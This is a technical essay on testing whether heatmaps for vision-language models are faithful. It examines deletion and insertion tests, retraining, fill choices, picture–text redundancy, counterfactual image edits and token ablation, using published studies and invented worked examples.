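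EAGLE's areas are still useful for comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest that they indicate an upper bound for such maps, and TAM's insertion area of 0.58 is well below EAGLE's 0.81. A fairer test of EAGLE would search with one kind of fill, such as black, and score the resulting ranking with another, such as blur. The pointing game is also fairer because EAGLE's search doesn't use boxes, but it measures location rather than whether the model relied on the region.

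### The hole in the picture

When the probability of "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the model may have lost the evidence it relied on, but it may also be responding to a strange picture with a hole in it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL 7B wrongly answered that there was no truck in a photograph of sheep on a road. After the researchers removed the regions that EAGLE had selected, the model correctly answered that there was a truck, but described it as partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

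In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a classifier that named 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, and most of the first drop occurred because the original classifier had not been trained on pictures like them.

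Their remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after random removals.

They first tried this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 numbers per example carried information. They deliberately used the worst ranking, which put the useless numbers on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless numbers, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until they had removed all the useless numbers, 75% of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

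In ROAR's tests on three sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work when the model was not retrained. After retraining, they were no better than random rankings or an edge detector at finding the informative pixels. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the picture did far better than random.

Retraining has several faults of its own, so ROAR now matters mainly for the problem it exposed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the heatmaps. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore reveals more about which features are informative in the dataset than about the particular model. A new model might learn to write "cat" from the branch alone, but that wouldn't show that the original model had ignored the cat.

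The new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map always covers cats exactly, every picture of a cat has a cat-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise. ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), blurring alone brought one method's ROAR score level with those of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind.

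Retraining also takes too much computation to be practical for most multimodal models. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. That was feasible with a modest-sized classifier, but nobody is likely to train a large language model thousands of times to check heatmaps.

### What to put where the cat was

Without retraining, one can at least choose the fill carefully. For their insertion test, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred copy of the photograph, because sharp-edged regions on a plain background can create false evidence. An oval region, for example, might make a classifier answer "balloon". For their deletion test, they used a constant colour, because blurring small regions had little effect when a good classifier could fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

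Every fill can mislead in either direction:

| Fill | Why "cat" might stay likely | Why "cat" might fall for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | The hole has the shape of a cat | The model starts to describe the hole |
| Blur | The colour and rough shape survive | "A" now leads to "blurry" |
| Inpainting (background generated by another model) | The tail or shadow remains | The generated background contains a new object |

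Filling the removed region with black is a particular problem for cats, because a black shape with two pointed ears looks a lot like a black cat. EAGLE's regions follow colour boundaries, so removing them can leave that shape. Painting over a rectangle around the cat avoids this but also hides some leaves. Inpainting gives the most natural picture, but someone should check it before using it, because the generator may have put another animal on the branch.

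The choice of fill also makes published areas under the curve hard to compare. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes two insertion tests that both start from a blurred picture, but one blurs the whole picture evenly and the other blurs it segment by segment, so the same heatmap can have a different area in each. If "cat" becomes unlikely with a grey fill, a blur and an inpainted background, removing the cat is a more convincing explanation for the drop than any one of the fills.

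### Small removals and random regions

The strangest pictures come from the end of the deletion curve, when most of the photograph is gone. Half of the curve describes pictures with more than half of their content missing. Liang and colleagues therefore report results after removing only the top 10%, 20% or 30%, before large masks and unnatural pictures dominate the score. They compared ERCR with TAM and with plain projection onto the word's weights, using object words from COCO captions. Their average drops in log-probability convert to the following shares of a word's original probability:

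| Model | Left after removing plain projection's top 10% | Left after removing TAM's top 10% | Left after removing ERCR's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 42% | 39% | 30% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 85% | 47% | 35% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88% | 34% | 29% |
| InternVL3-2B | 83% | 38% | 28% |

The removal test gives better evidence for TAM than its overlap with object outlines, which tidier maps alone could have improved. For the three InternVL models, the regions TAM ranked highest mattered much more than those plain projection ranked highest. For Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM's advantage over plain projection was small. ERCR, which had beaten TAM on overlap, also beat it in this test for all four models.

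The shape of the removed area might still explain part of the difference. Plain projection gives speckled maps, so its top 10% may be scattered patches, and the model can infer a small missing patch from its neighbours. The top 10% of a smoother map may be a single blob that covers the cat's whole head. Removing that blob could lower the probability of "cat" more, even if its patches are individually no more important.

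The case for small removals doesn't extend to insertion, because restoring 10% of the photograph leaves the other 90% blank, and Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid that kind of picture. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion for a similar reason, since the early steps stay close to the original photograph. By 30%, Liang and colleagues' insertion test also hardly distinguished the methods on Qwen2-VL-2B, with log-probability gains of 2.74 for plain projection, 2.79 for TAM and 2.83 for ERCR.

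Removing too little can also make a perfect heatmap look wrong. If the cat covers a quarter of the picture, removing 10% of the picture leaves more than half of the cat in view. "Cat" might stay likely, so it helps to try removing regions of several sizes.

The drop needs a control, whatever its size. Hooker and colleagues included random rankings in their study to check whether a method beat guessing. The equivalent for a single caption is to remove random regions of the same size as the highlighted one, with the same fill and the same fixed "A". In an invented example, removing the highlighted region lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.30. If removing each of 100 random regions leaves it at 0.84 on average, removing a region of that size accounts for only 0.06 of the drop. If the average is 0.35 instead, removing almost any region of that size would have lowered the probability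 about as much, so the drop provides very little evidence about the map.

The random regions should match the highlighted region in shape as well as size, because removing one blob damages a picture differently from removing scattered patches. They should not all lie near the edges, because a map that always marked the centre would then easily outperform them on this test.

Removing another prominent object provides a stricter test. In the worked example, removing the bananas left the probability of "cat" at 0.88, while removing the cat left it at 0.30. The two removed regions were the same size, so damage from the hole can't easily explain the difference.

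## What if the model would have said "cat" without seeing the cat?

Painting over the cat can leave "cat" almost as likely as before, even if the model used the cat when it wrote the caption. This happens when something else, such as the prompt, the caption's earlier words or the rest of the scene, is enough on its own to produce the word.

The prompt "Describe this image" gives no hint of a cat, but "What is the cat sitting on?" makes "cat" likely in the answer whatever the photograph shows. Earlier words in a sentence have a similar effect, so "bananas" is likely after "a banana tree with green". Other objects in the picture, such as a scratching post, a basket and a bowl of dry food, could also make "cat" likely when no cat is there.

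Two removals help tell these sources apart. If "cat" stays likely after someone blanks the whole picture, the text is enough to produce the word. If "cat" stays likely after someone removes only the cat but becomes less likely when the whole picture is blanked, the rest of the scene was probably prompting the word. The tennis-racket question from Ky and colleagues needs both removals. They attribute the model's steady confidence to the text, but a net or a player in mid-serve would also suggest a racket, and removing the box around the racket would leave both in view.

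Two sources are redundant if each is enough without the other. When the text and the cat are redundant, changing the cat with the text in place doesn't change the probability of "cat", so a map that marks the cat is wrong by the definition of reliance. If the text is also removed, changing the cat may change the probability a great deal. The map is then right about the effect the cat could have alone but wrong about the difference it made in the original caption, and one score per patch can't express both.

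### Removing the picture and the text together

Ky and colleagues consider an extreme case where the model is certain of its answer from the picture alone and equally certain from the question alone. Removing patches while keeping the question never lowers the probability, so even a perfect map gets a deletion area of 1, the worst possible. Its insertion area is also 1, the best possible, but a random map gets the same score.

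Their remedy is to remove patches and words both separately and together. For each share *k* of the ranking, they compute

$$\text{synergy}(k) = p(I_{-k}, T_{-k}) - p(I_{-k}, T) - p(I, T_{-k}) + p(I, T)$$

Here *I* is the picture and *T* is the question. *I*<sub>−k</sub> is the picture with its top-ranked patches heavily blurred, and *T*<sub>−k</sub> is the question with its top-ranked words replaced by blank placeholders. The result is positive when the picture and question together have an effect that neither has alone. A matching insertion version starts with everything blurred or blank and restores the top-ranked parts. The final score is the average of the areas under the two curves.

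Three invented cases show what the formula measures when someone removes everything:

| | Nothing removed | Picture removed | Text removed | Both removed | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model needs both | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Either is enough | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Model ignores the picture | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The second case gives 0.10 − 0.90 − 0.85 + 0.95 = −0.70. The formula therefore distinguishes cases of redundancy from cases where the model ignored the picture, which a flat deletion curve can't do.

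As a score for maps, it has a serious flaw. Every map's curve starts at 0, when nothing is missing, and ends at the value in the last column, when everything is. The map affects only how early the curve gets there. Suppose half of the patches and half of the words carry all the evidence. One map ranks that half first and another ranks it last. With the values at the start, middle and end of each curve, the areas are:

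| | Evidence ranked first | Evidence ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Model needs both | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Either is enough | −0.53 | −0.18 |

The better map gets the better score when the model needs both, but it gets the worse score when either is enough, because it reaches −0.70 sooner. So on a redundant question, the metric gives a higher score to a map that gets the order wrong, although Ky and colleagues write that it mitigates the problems redundancy causes. A user could avoid this by first computing the end value, which takes four runs of the model, and setting aside the questions where that value is negative.

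The metric was checked against the Shapley interaction index, a standard game-theory measure of how much two players gain by cooperating. The index averages the same four-way difference over many backgrounds, with different parts of the remaining picture and text present. The patches and words were bundled into eight groups to make the index computable. Over 200 examples, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.92, and the new metric took 11 seconds per example instead of 281. This agreement supports using the metric as a faster substitute for the index, but it doesn't help with redundancy, because the index also goes negative when either source alone is enough.

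### Who wins when picture and text must combine?

Ky and colleagues argue against ordinary removal tests largely because the tests produce conflicting rankings of explanation methods, which they call an "evaluation collapse". They scored eight methods and a random baseline by insertion area minus deletion area, once on image patches with the question intact and once on the question's words with the image intact. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was −0.06 overall, 0.22 on RePOPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present) and 0.50 on MMStar (multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer without the image).

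A method may be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, so that conclusion goes too far. The methods' scores on the picture test also barely differed on Qwen2.5-VL, one of the three models. Every method's average score on every dataset, including the random baseline's, was between −0.005 and 0.008. Either blurring the picture hardly changed the answers or none of the maps was better than chance, and in both cases the order of the methods is mostly noise.

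They then scored the methods by synergy on the three models and three datasets. They used a statistical model to estimate each method's gain over random maps, allowing for differences between models, datasets and questions.

| Method | Average synergy score | Estimated gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input×Gradients | 0.090 | 0.017 |
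| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

AttnLRP ranked first, although its maps had overlapped poorly with object outlines in Li and colleagues' comparison. Its lead over random maps is statistically clear but small. Scores for individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than four times that lead. Random maps scored so well because their curves end at the same value as the other methods' curves.

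The benchmark doesn't test whether a method can explain why the model chose one answer over the other. Rollout multiplies the attention maps of successive layers, so its map, like any plain attention map, is the same for "Yes" as for "No", yet it came second.

Ky and colleagues suggest that TAM and LLaVA-CAM trailed because they behave like object detectors, marking what a person expects to see. Their own examples don't fit this explanation. In one, the model was asked whether a picture contained a person. The person sat at the far right of a boat, but both methods put nearly all their weight on the cattle in the middle, whereas an object detector would have found the person.

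The words tested in this benchmark, which were "Yes", "No" and option letters such as "B", may better explain TAM's low score. TAM first looks for patches whose vectors resemble the word's, which makes sense for "cat" but much less for "B". The low score is therefore weak evidence about TAM's maps for nouns in captions, which did better in removal tests.

TAM and LLaVA-CAM also trailed without the new metric. In the ordinary picture test on the other two models, LLaVA-1.5 and a small InternVL, Rollout beat both methods on all three datasets. These results don't fit the paper's claim that such methods look good under picture removal and collapse under text removal.

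Ky and colleagues left out captions because a prompt such as "Describe this image" is the same every time and offers little to rank. One could adapt their test by treating the earlier words of the caption as the text. To test "bananas", one might remove the earlier word "banana", leaving "A cat is perched on a tree with green". One would then measure the probability of "bananas" after each version of the text, with and without the fruit in the image. If the probability falls only when both the fruit and the word "banana" are missing, the two are redundant.

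### Dividing the credit between picture and text

Some tools rank image patches and words in a single list. *Tracing the Evidence* shows that a low rank for the cat in such a list may come from how the tool scales its scores rather than from the model relying on the text. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods ranked no patches among their top ten tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question filled much of those lists. VTRACE ranked seven patches in its top ten.

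VTRACE adjusts the balance with a separate measurement. It masks the picture, the prompt and then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the drops are *D*<sub>I</sub>, *D*<sub>T</sub> and *D*<sub>IT</sub>, the credit for the picture is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

and the prompt gets the rest of *D*<sub>IT</sub>. This is the average of what the picture adds when the prompt is present and what it adds when the prompt is absent.

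In the three invented cases above, the picture's share of the credit is 50% when the model needs both sources, 49% when either is enough and 0% when the model doesn't use the picture. The share therefore still credits redundant evidence, which is an advantage over the synergy score. But the share alone hardly distinguishes a picture that the model needs from one that duplicates the text. Both measures use the same four probabilities, so anyone who has computed one can calculate the other without further measurements.

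VTRACE then multiplies all patch scores by one factor, so that the totals for picture and text match their shares. This can't change the ranking of the patches, so a heatmap of the picture alone looks the same before and after. In *Tracing the Evidence*, the adjustment lowered the deletion area from 0.200 to 0.187 when the test removed patches and words together, and made no difference when the test removed only patches. Counting indirect routes through intermediate words had a much larger effect, since the joint deletion area was 0.273 without them.

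Across six sets of visual reasoning questions, VTRACE's joint deletion areas were on average about 18% lower than those of the best competing method. AttnLRP also beat Rollout on both deletion and insertion in all six sets, so their near-tie in the synergy benchmark may not carry over to other models and tasks.

The joint test still leaves one source of redundancy because it holds the model's written response fixed. Once the response contains "badge", that word can help predict "officer" even with the officer's cap removed.

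### A score for guesswork

Chen and colleagues wanted to say, for each word, whether the model wrote it from visual evidence or from its language prior. After EAGLE has ranked the regions, it adds them to a blank picture one by one and records the probability of the word. The influence score is

$$\text{influence} = \sum_{r=1}^{N}\big(p_r - \min_j p_j\big)$$

where *p*<sub>r</sub> is the probability with the first *r* of *N* regions visible and the earlier words fixed. A word that doesn't depend on the picture scores 0.

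The algorithm in the paper's supplement computes something different. It subtracts each probability from the maximum, instead of subtracting the minimum from each probability. With four regions and invented numbers, the two versions disagree:

| Word | One region | Two | Three | All four | Formula | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.69 | 0.59 |
| "perched" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.51 |
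| "on" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The formula and the algorithm both correctly give "on" a 0, but they rank the other words differently. The formula scores "cat" as more dependent on the picture than "perched", and the algorithm does the reverse. This is because the formula gives higher scores to words whose probability rises early, while the algorithm gives higher scores to words that need most of the picture. A published influence score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

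The formula has another weakness: it takes the minimum only over pictures with at least one region visible, leaving out the blank picture. Suppose revealing a first region that contains a small cat raises the probability of "cat" from 0.02 to 0.60, and revealing three more regions brings it to 0.61, 0.62 and 0.62. The influence score is then only 0.05, nearly as low as for "on", although the word depends almost entirely on the picture. Including the blank picture in the minimum raises the score to 2.37.

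Even with these repairs, a low score for "bananas" would mean only that the picture added little once the model had the words "a banana tree with green". The model may still have recognised the bananas.

How much the model can guess without the picture varies a lot with the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests of whole responses from LLaVA-1.5, the deletion area with EAGLE's ranking was 0.46 for captions and 0.75 for answers to visual questions. Most words in the answers stayed likely as the picture disappeared. Counting only the words whose probability clearly changed when the whole picture was masked lowered the areas to 0.28 and 0.50. An average over all words in a response therefore mixes maps for words that depended on the picture with maps for words that barely did.

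### Objects that aren't there

In an object hallucination, the model certainly said the word without seeing the object. The picture may contribute to the error, as may the language prior, which people often blame. Chen and colleagues searched for the image regions behind three open models' wrong answers on RePOPE.

Besides the surfboard that LLaVA-1.5 mistook for a snowboard, the search traced other errors to specific parts of the picture. Qwen2.5-VL reported a mobile phone where a reflective patch looked like a screen, and a bicycle where the background contained round patterns. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that lay partly under a fork, but recognised it once the head of the fork was removed. On average, correcting an answer with EAGLE required removing 73% to 83% less of the picture than with the best competing method, depending on the model.

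These cases count against Lv and colleagues' assumption that a word without proper visual support must come from linguistic habit. A model that mistakes round patterns for a bicycle is still using the picture, though badly. The question also contributes by naming the object, since the model might never have mentioned a bicycle if asked only to caption the same photograph.

But the corrections don't prove that the removed regions caused the errors. EAGLE searches for whatever makes the correct answer more likely, and if a model is close to undecided between "Yes" and "No", removing any of several regions might change its answer. It would help to run the same search on questions the model answered correctly. If removing a tenth of the picture spoils correct answers as easily as it fixes wrong ones, the search has found a way to change the model's answers but may not have found the source of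 the mistake.

The direction of the correction also matters. When a model wrongly reports a backpack, general damage to the picture could be enough to turn "Yes" into "No". Such damage is a less likely explanation for a correction from "No" to "Yes", as with the spoon, because a hole in the picture rarely makes an object easier to see.

### Editing the cat out of the picture

A counterfactual image changes one thing and keeps the rest natural. Removing only the cat directly tests whether the model would still say "cat" about the same scene. It also avoids leaving a black patch like the one that made Qwen2.5-VL talk about an edited photo.

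In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about parts of objects. They chose 118 photographs by hand and removed one expected part from each, such as the horizontal stabilizer of an aeroplane. An image-editing model made most of the edits, and people made the rest with an eraser tool. People then checked every result and threw out the failed or unnatural ones. The researchers asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

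On the original photographs, the models said the part was visible 93% to 98% of the time. On the edited ones, they correctly said "not visible" only 44.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of the time. Labs have since released stronger models, so these figures may be out of date. With 118 pictures, each figure also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and Guo and colleagues rightly present the set as a demonstration, not a ranking of models.

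They also told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part. When this message came after the first answer, Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48.3% to 73.7%, but several other models hardly changed. Letting three of the models crop the picture and adjust its contrast helped little. In one case, the cropped image clearly showed that the stabilizer was missing, but the model's answer attributed its absence to the cropping.

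Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reported the part as visible in 55.9% of the edited pictures. A heatmap of the original photograph could have marked the stabilizer exactly, even though the rest of the aeroplane would have been enough to produce the same answer. A faithful map might well have marked the tail instead.

Two features of the test limit how far this applies to "cat". The test question names the missing part, whereas a caption prompt doesn't mention the cat. The test also records only the answers, so it would miss a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 in the probability a model assigns to a stabilizer being visible, even though that fall would count as reliance.

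*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does record probabilities, on a much larger set of edited pictures. One model identifies a small removable object, and an image editor removes it and fills the gap. Automatic filters then reject an edit if it changed more than 20% of the pixels, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the identified object. Of 14,000 candidates from two datasets, 5,307 passed.

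The paper's most useful addition is a control for the editing itself. For 500 pictures, the researchers also told the editor to reproduce the photograph without removing anything. They measured how far Qwen3.5-9B's answer probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different):

| How the model answered | Reproduced without removal | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | 0.035 | 0.096 |
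| Reasoning first, then answer | 0.079 | 0.138 |

Removing an object changed the probabilities more than reproducing the picture did, so the edits measure something about the objects. But reproduction alone changed the probabilities more than a third as much as removal when the model answered first, and more than half as much when it reasoned first. Without this control, a researcher would attribute all of the change to the object.

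Some edits also fail. In a manual check of 141 examples, 87.9% had a correct edit and description. In a separate check of 60 pairs, annotators judged that the editor had removed the intended object in 93.3% of cases and that the task still made sense in 86.1%.

The paper uses its pairs to test whether written explanations mention an object more often when removing it has a larger effect. Averaged over eight models, the correlation was 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the model answered first, and 0.20 and 0.13 when it reasoned first. The same design would work for heatmaps, using the share of the heat on the object instead of the mention. The test would then be whether removing objects with more heat causes larger drops. A method that always highlights the most prominent object would do badly on pairs where removing that object has no effect.

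The banana-tree photograph would need its own edits, and the automatic filters might reject them because a large cat can cover more than 20% of the picture. Replacing the cat with a parrot would be a useful alternative to removing it. A caption of the empty tree is unlikely to start with an animal, and that alone would make "cat" unlikely after "A". With the parrot, the caption can still start with an animal on a branch, and only the kind of animal has changed. Moving the cat to a sofa would test whether the word depends on the tree.

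Each edited picture also needs a control, which is a copy that the editor has reproduced without replacing the cat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "cat" is 0.62 for the original, 0.55 for the reproduction and 0.03 after the cat is replaced. Reproduction by the editor then accounts for the first 0.07 of the drop, and replacing the cat accounts for the other 0.52.

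## Do the highlighted patches carry the information the model uses?

The language model receives visual tokens instead of the photograph, and most heatmap methods score those tokens. A model can rely on the cat in the picture without using the tokens at the cat's position, so painting over pixels can't show whether the model used the highlighted tokens.

### What the token at the cat's position contains

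In LLaVA-1.5, each visual token starts as one patch, but in each of the vision encoder's many layers, every patch can use information from every other patch. By the last layer, the token at the cat's ear may also carry information about the leaves, and a token on the leaves may carry information about the cat. The language model then mixes the tokens again, but each position can use information only from earlier ones. The patches are ordered row by row from the top, so tokens at the cat's paws can use information from those at its ears, but not the reverse.

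Some tokens on background patches have unusually long vectors and seem to store global features of the image. Darcet and colleagues found these register tokens in vision encoders, including a version of CLIP, the type of encoder in LLaVA-1.5, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024). If a model learned about the cat from a register token in the sky, a faithful map of the tokens would highlight the sky.

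Other tokens receive a lot of attention but seem to contribute almost nothing. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined attention maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B for words such as "banana", "knife" and "cup". Each map also highlighted a few patches unrelated to the word, in the same places whatever the word was. The researchers call these patches visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, receive high attention weights.

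The sinks are easy to recognise from their vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they have extremely large values in entry 1415 or entry 2533, as does the token that marks the start of the text. Kang and colleagues therefore compute

$$\phi(\mathbf{x}) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\ 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

where *D* is the number of entries in the vector **x**. The denominator is the typical size of an entry, and they count a token as a sink if φ is at least 20. Removing the visual sinks did not significantly affect the model's responses.

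They first called these patches irrelevant because the patches didn't match the word, which is a judgement about what seems plausible. The removal experiment supports that judgement with evidence about the model. Anyone drawing an attention map can compute φ for each patch and exclude the sinks before scaling the colours. Otherwise, a sink in the sky may appear bright red and the cat pale.

### Erasing pixels or replacing tokens

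Painting over the cat changes the picture before the vision encoder processes it, so no token receives direct information about the cat. In token ablation, the encoder processes the complete picture, and the experimenter then replaces the tokens at the cat's position with an uninformative vector. Any information the encoder had already copied from those positions to other tokens remains.

If *S* is the set of positions to ablate, the language model receives

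$$\mathbf{e}'_i = \begin{cases} \bar{\mathbf{e}} & \text{if } i \in S \\ \mathbf{e}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where **e**<sub>i</sub> is the original visual token and **ē** is an average token. Neo and colleagues averaged the visual tokens of 50,000 photographs. They chose an average so that the replacement would have a typical length, but this can only be roughly true, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel and leave a shorter average. A block of identical tokens is also unlike anything in a real photograph, so token ablation needs controls just as pixel deletion does.

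The two experiments answer different questions, and comparing their results helps to locate the information:

| "Cat" after painting over the cat | "Cat" after replacing its tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely | Less likely | The model used information at the cat's position |
| Less likely | As likely as before | The model relied on the cat, but the information had spread to other tokens |
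| As likely as before | Less likely | The tokens held something else that mattered, or the replacement disturbed the model |
| As likely as before | As likely as before | Something else is enough to produce the word |

In the second row, a heatmap on the cat would be right about the picture but wrong about the tokens.

### Object tokens against gradient-ranked tokens

Neo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs that each contained one small target object. They kept a photograph only if the model identified the object in the original but not when noise covered it. They then replaced various sets of visual tokens and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The model had to describe the picture, say whether the object was there, or complete an answer that began "It is a" to an open question such as "What is on the bed?"

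| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest gradients (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Registers (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Replacing the object's own tokens spoiled only a third of the descriptions. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well more than doubled that share. This is probably because the encoder had spread information about the object to those tokens, although the wider area also contains some of the object's surroundings. The register tokens hardly mattered for these tasks. They may still store something about the whole scene, but the model didn't need it to name one object.

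The sample for LLaVA-1.5 is probably much smaller than the 4,318 photographs that passed the filters. Allowing for rounding, every figure for object and gradient tokens in the first two columns is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests that only 39 photographs were used. The figures for a related model, LLaVA-Phi, suggest a sample of several hundred and show a wider gap between object and gradient tokens. Replacing the object tokens and their neighbours spoiled 86% of its yes-or-no answers, compared with 27% for the 40 tokens with the highest gradients.

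Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. They asked three models to list the objects in COCO photographs and checked whether each list included the target. To exclude guesses from context, they also used software to remove the target and fill in the background. They kept an object only if all three models listed it for the original and did not list it for the edited copy, which left 2,248 of 6,403 objects. The filter was necessary because the models listed a removed object 27% to 45% of the time.

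| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Random | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| Highest gradients | 44.0% | 49.2% | 71.0% |
| Object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |

In the LLaVA models, each replacement covered about 8% of the tokens. In InternVL3.5, the random and gradient sets covered 16% of the tokens, slightly more than the object sets, but replacing them still did less damage. The top row is puzzling because the filter should have left only objects that the models could identify. The filter may have used a different prompt.

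The gradient ranking clearly contains some information about what the models used, because replacing its top tokens did much more damage than replacing random ones. But a faithful ranking should put the most important tokens first, and the tokens within the object's outline were, as a set, more important than the top tokens in the gradient ranking. So if a gradient map highlights a branch and leaves the cat dark, the map may well be wrong about what the model used, at least for pictures like these.

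Both studies tested integrated gradients, not Grad-CAM, so their results don't rule out every gradient heatmap. The tokens with the highest gradients may also be scattered, and removing scattered patches can do less damage than removing a block. Neo and colleagues computed the gradients for the answer "Yes" and reused the ranking for the other two tasks, so their yes-or-no results are the fairest comparison. Removing the object and its neighbours still did more damage there, at 51% compared with 36% for the highest-gradient tokens.

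The gap also depends on the task. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked InternVL3.5 for a box around the object in PASCAL VOC photographs, replacing the object's tokens lowered its score from 86% to 26%. Replacing the tokens that had the highest gradients lowered it to 27%.

### One object, several copies

Tokens within an object's outline can carry redundant information about it. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced only the interior of each object, about 3% of the tokens, LLaVA-1.5 7B's score fell from 58.1% to 55.3%. When they also replaced the tokens around the edge, the score fell to 19.4%. Since the edge was almost enough without the interior, a map that marks only the middle of the cat could fail a token ablation test even though the middle tokens carry information about the cat.

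InternVL3.5 adds a second kind of redundancy. It encodes a large picture as detailed tiles and as a small copy of the whole picture, so the cat appears in two sets of tokens. Replacing the object's tokens only in the small copy lowered the score for listing objects by 9.5 percentage points, replacing them only in the tiles lowered it by 6.6, and replacing them in both lowered it by 50.1.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this synergy rather than redundancy, but each copy alone was mostly enough. A heatmap of only the small copy's tokens leaves out the tiles, so ablating the patches it highlights might barely affect "cat", even if the map is accurate for the tokens it covers.

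Both studies used only pictures in which the model needed the object, so they show where the information is when a model relies on an object, but not how often models rely on one. The random tokens were also scattered, whereas an object's tokens form a block.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, using photographs of two objects. They replaced one object's tokens with average tokens and asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B for a box around each object. Its score for the object with replaced tokens fell from 85% to 20%, while its score for the other object barely changed, from 87% to 86%. The pattern reversed when they replaced the other object's tokens instead, which general damage from the average tokens can't explain.

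But the same ablation barely affected questions about how the two objects were arranged, such as whether one was to the left of the other, with accuracy falling from 96.1% to 94.8%. The model may have worked out the arrangement from the remaining object, or from the block of average tokens, which still marks where the missing object was. Liu and colleagues also found small drops in two LLaVA-1.5 models, but the smaller model started at 25% on a four-way choice, which is no better than guessing. The Qwen result still suggests that the cat's tokens could matter a lot for "cat" and very little for "on", so each word needs its own test.

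### Information that arrives by another route

Neo and colleagues tested the direct route from the image tokens to the last position with attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero while the model runs. They stopped the last position from attending to the object's tokens and the adjacent ones. With this route blocked in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 kept 67% of its performance on the open questions.

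Replacing the same group of tokens before they entered the language model had made 87% of the correct answers wrong. Much of the information about the object must therefore have reached the answer indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question, and an attention map doesn't show these indirect routes.

Projection maps have a different problem. They show which words the vectors at the image positions resemble, but a vector may describe an object without its closest word being the object's name. Neo and colleagues tested 170 photographs with large objects. In the best layer for each photograph, the closest word matched the object's name at an average of only 23.7% of the object's positions. Many of the other positions may still have described the object. On a patterned sweater, for example, the closest tokens included the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond".

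A patch can also strongly resemble a word when the patch's original content doesn't affect the model's description. In a photograph of apples, some background patches resembled number words, possibly the number of apples. Replacing those tokens with the average didn't change the description, and the number words reappeared at the same positions. Neo and colleagues suggest that the language model's processing produces them there. A projection map for that number would highlight background patches whose original content the model didn't need.

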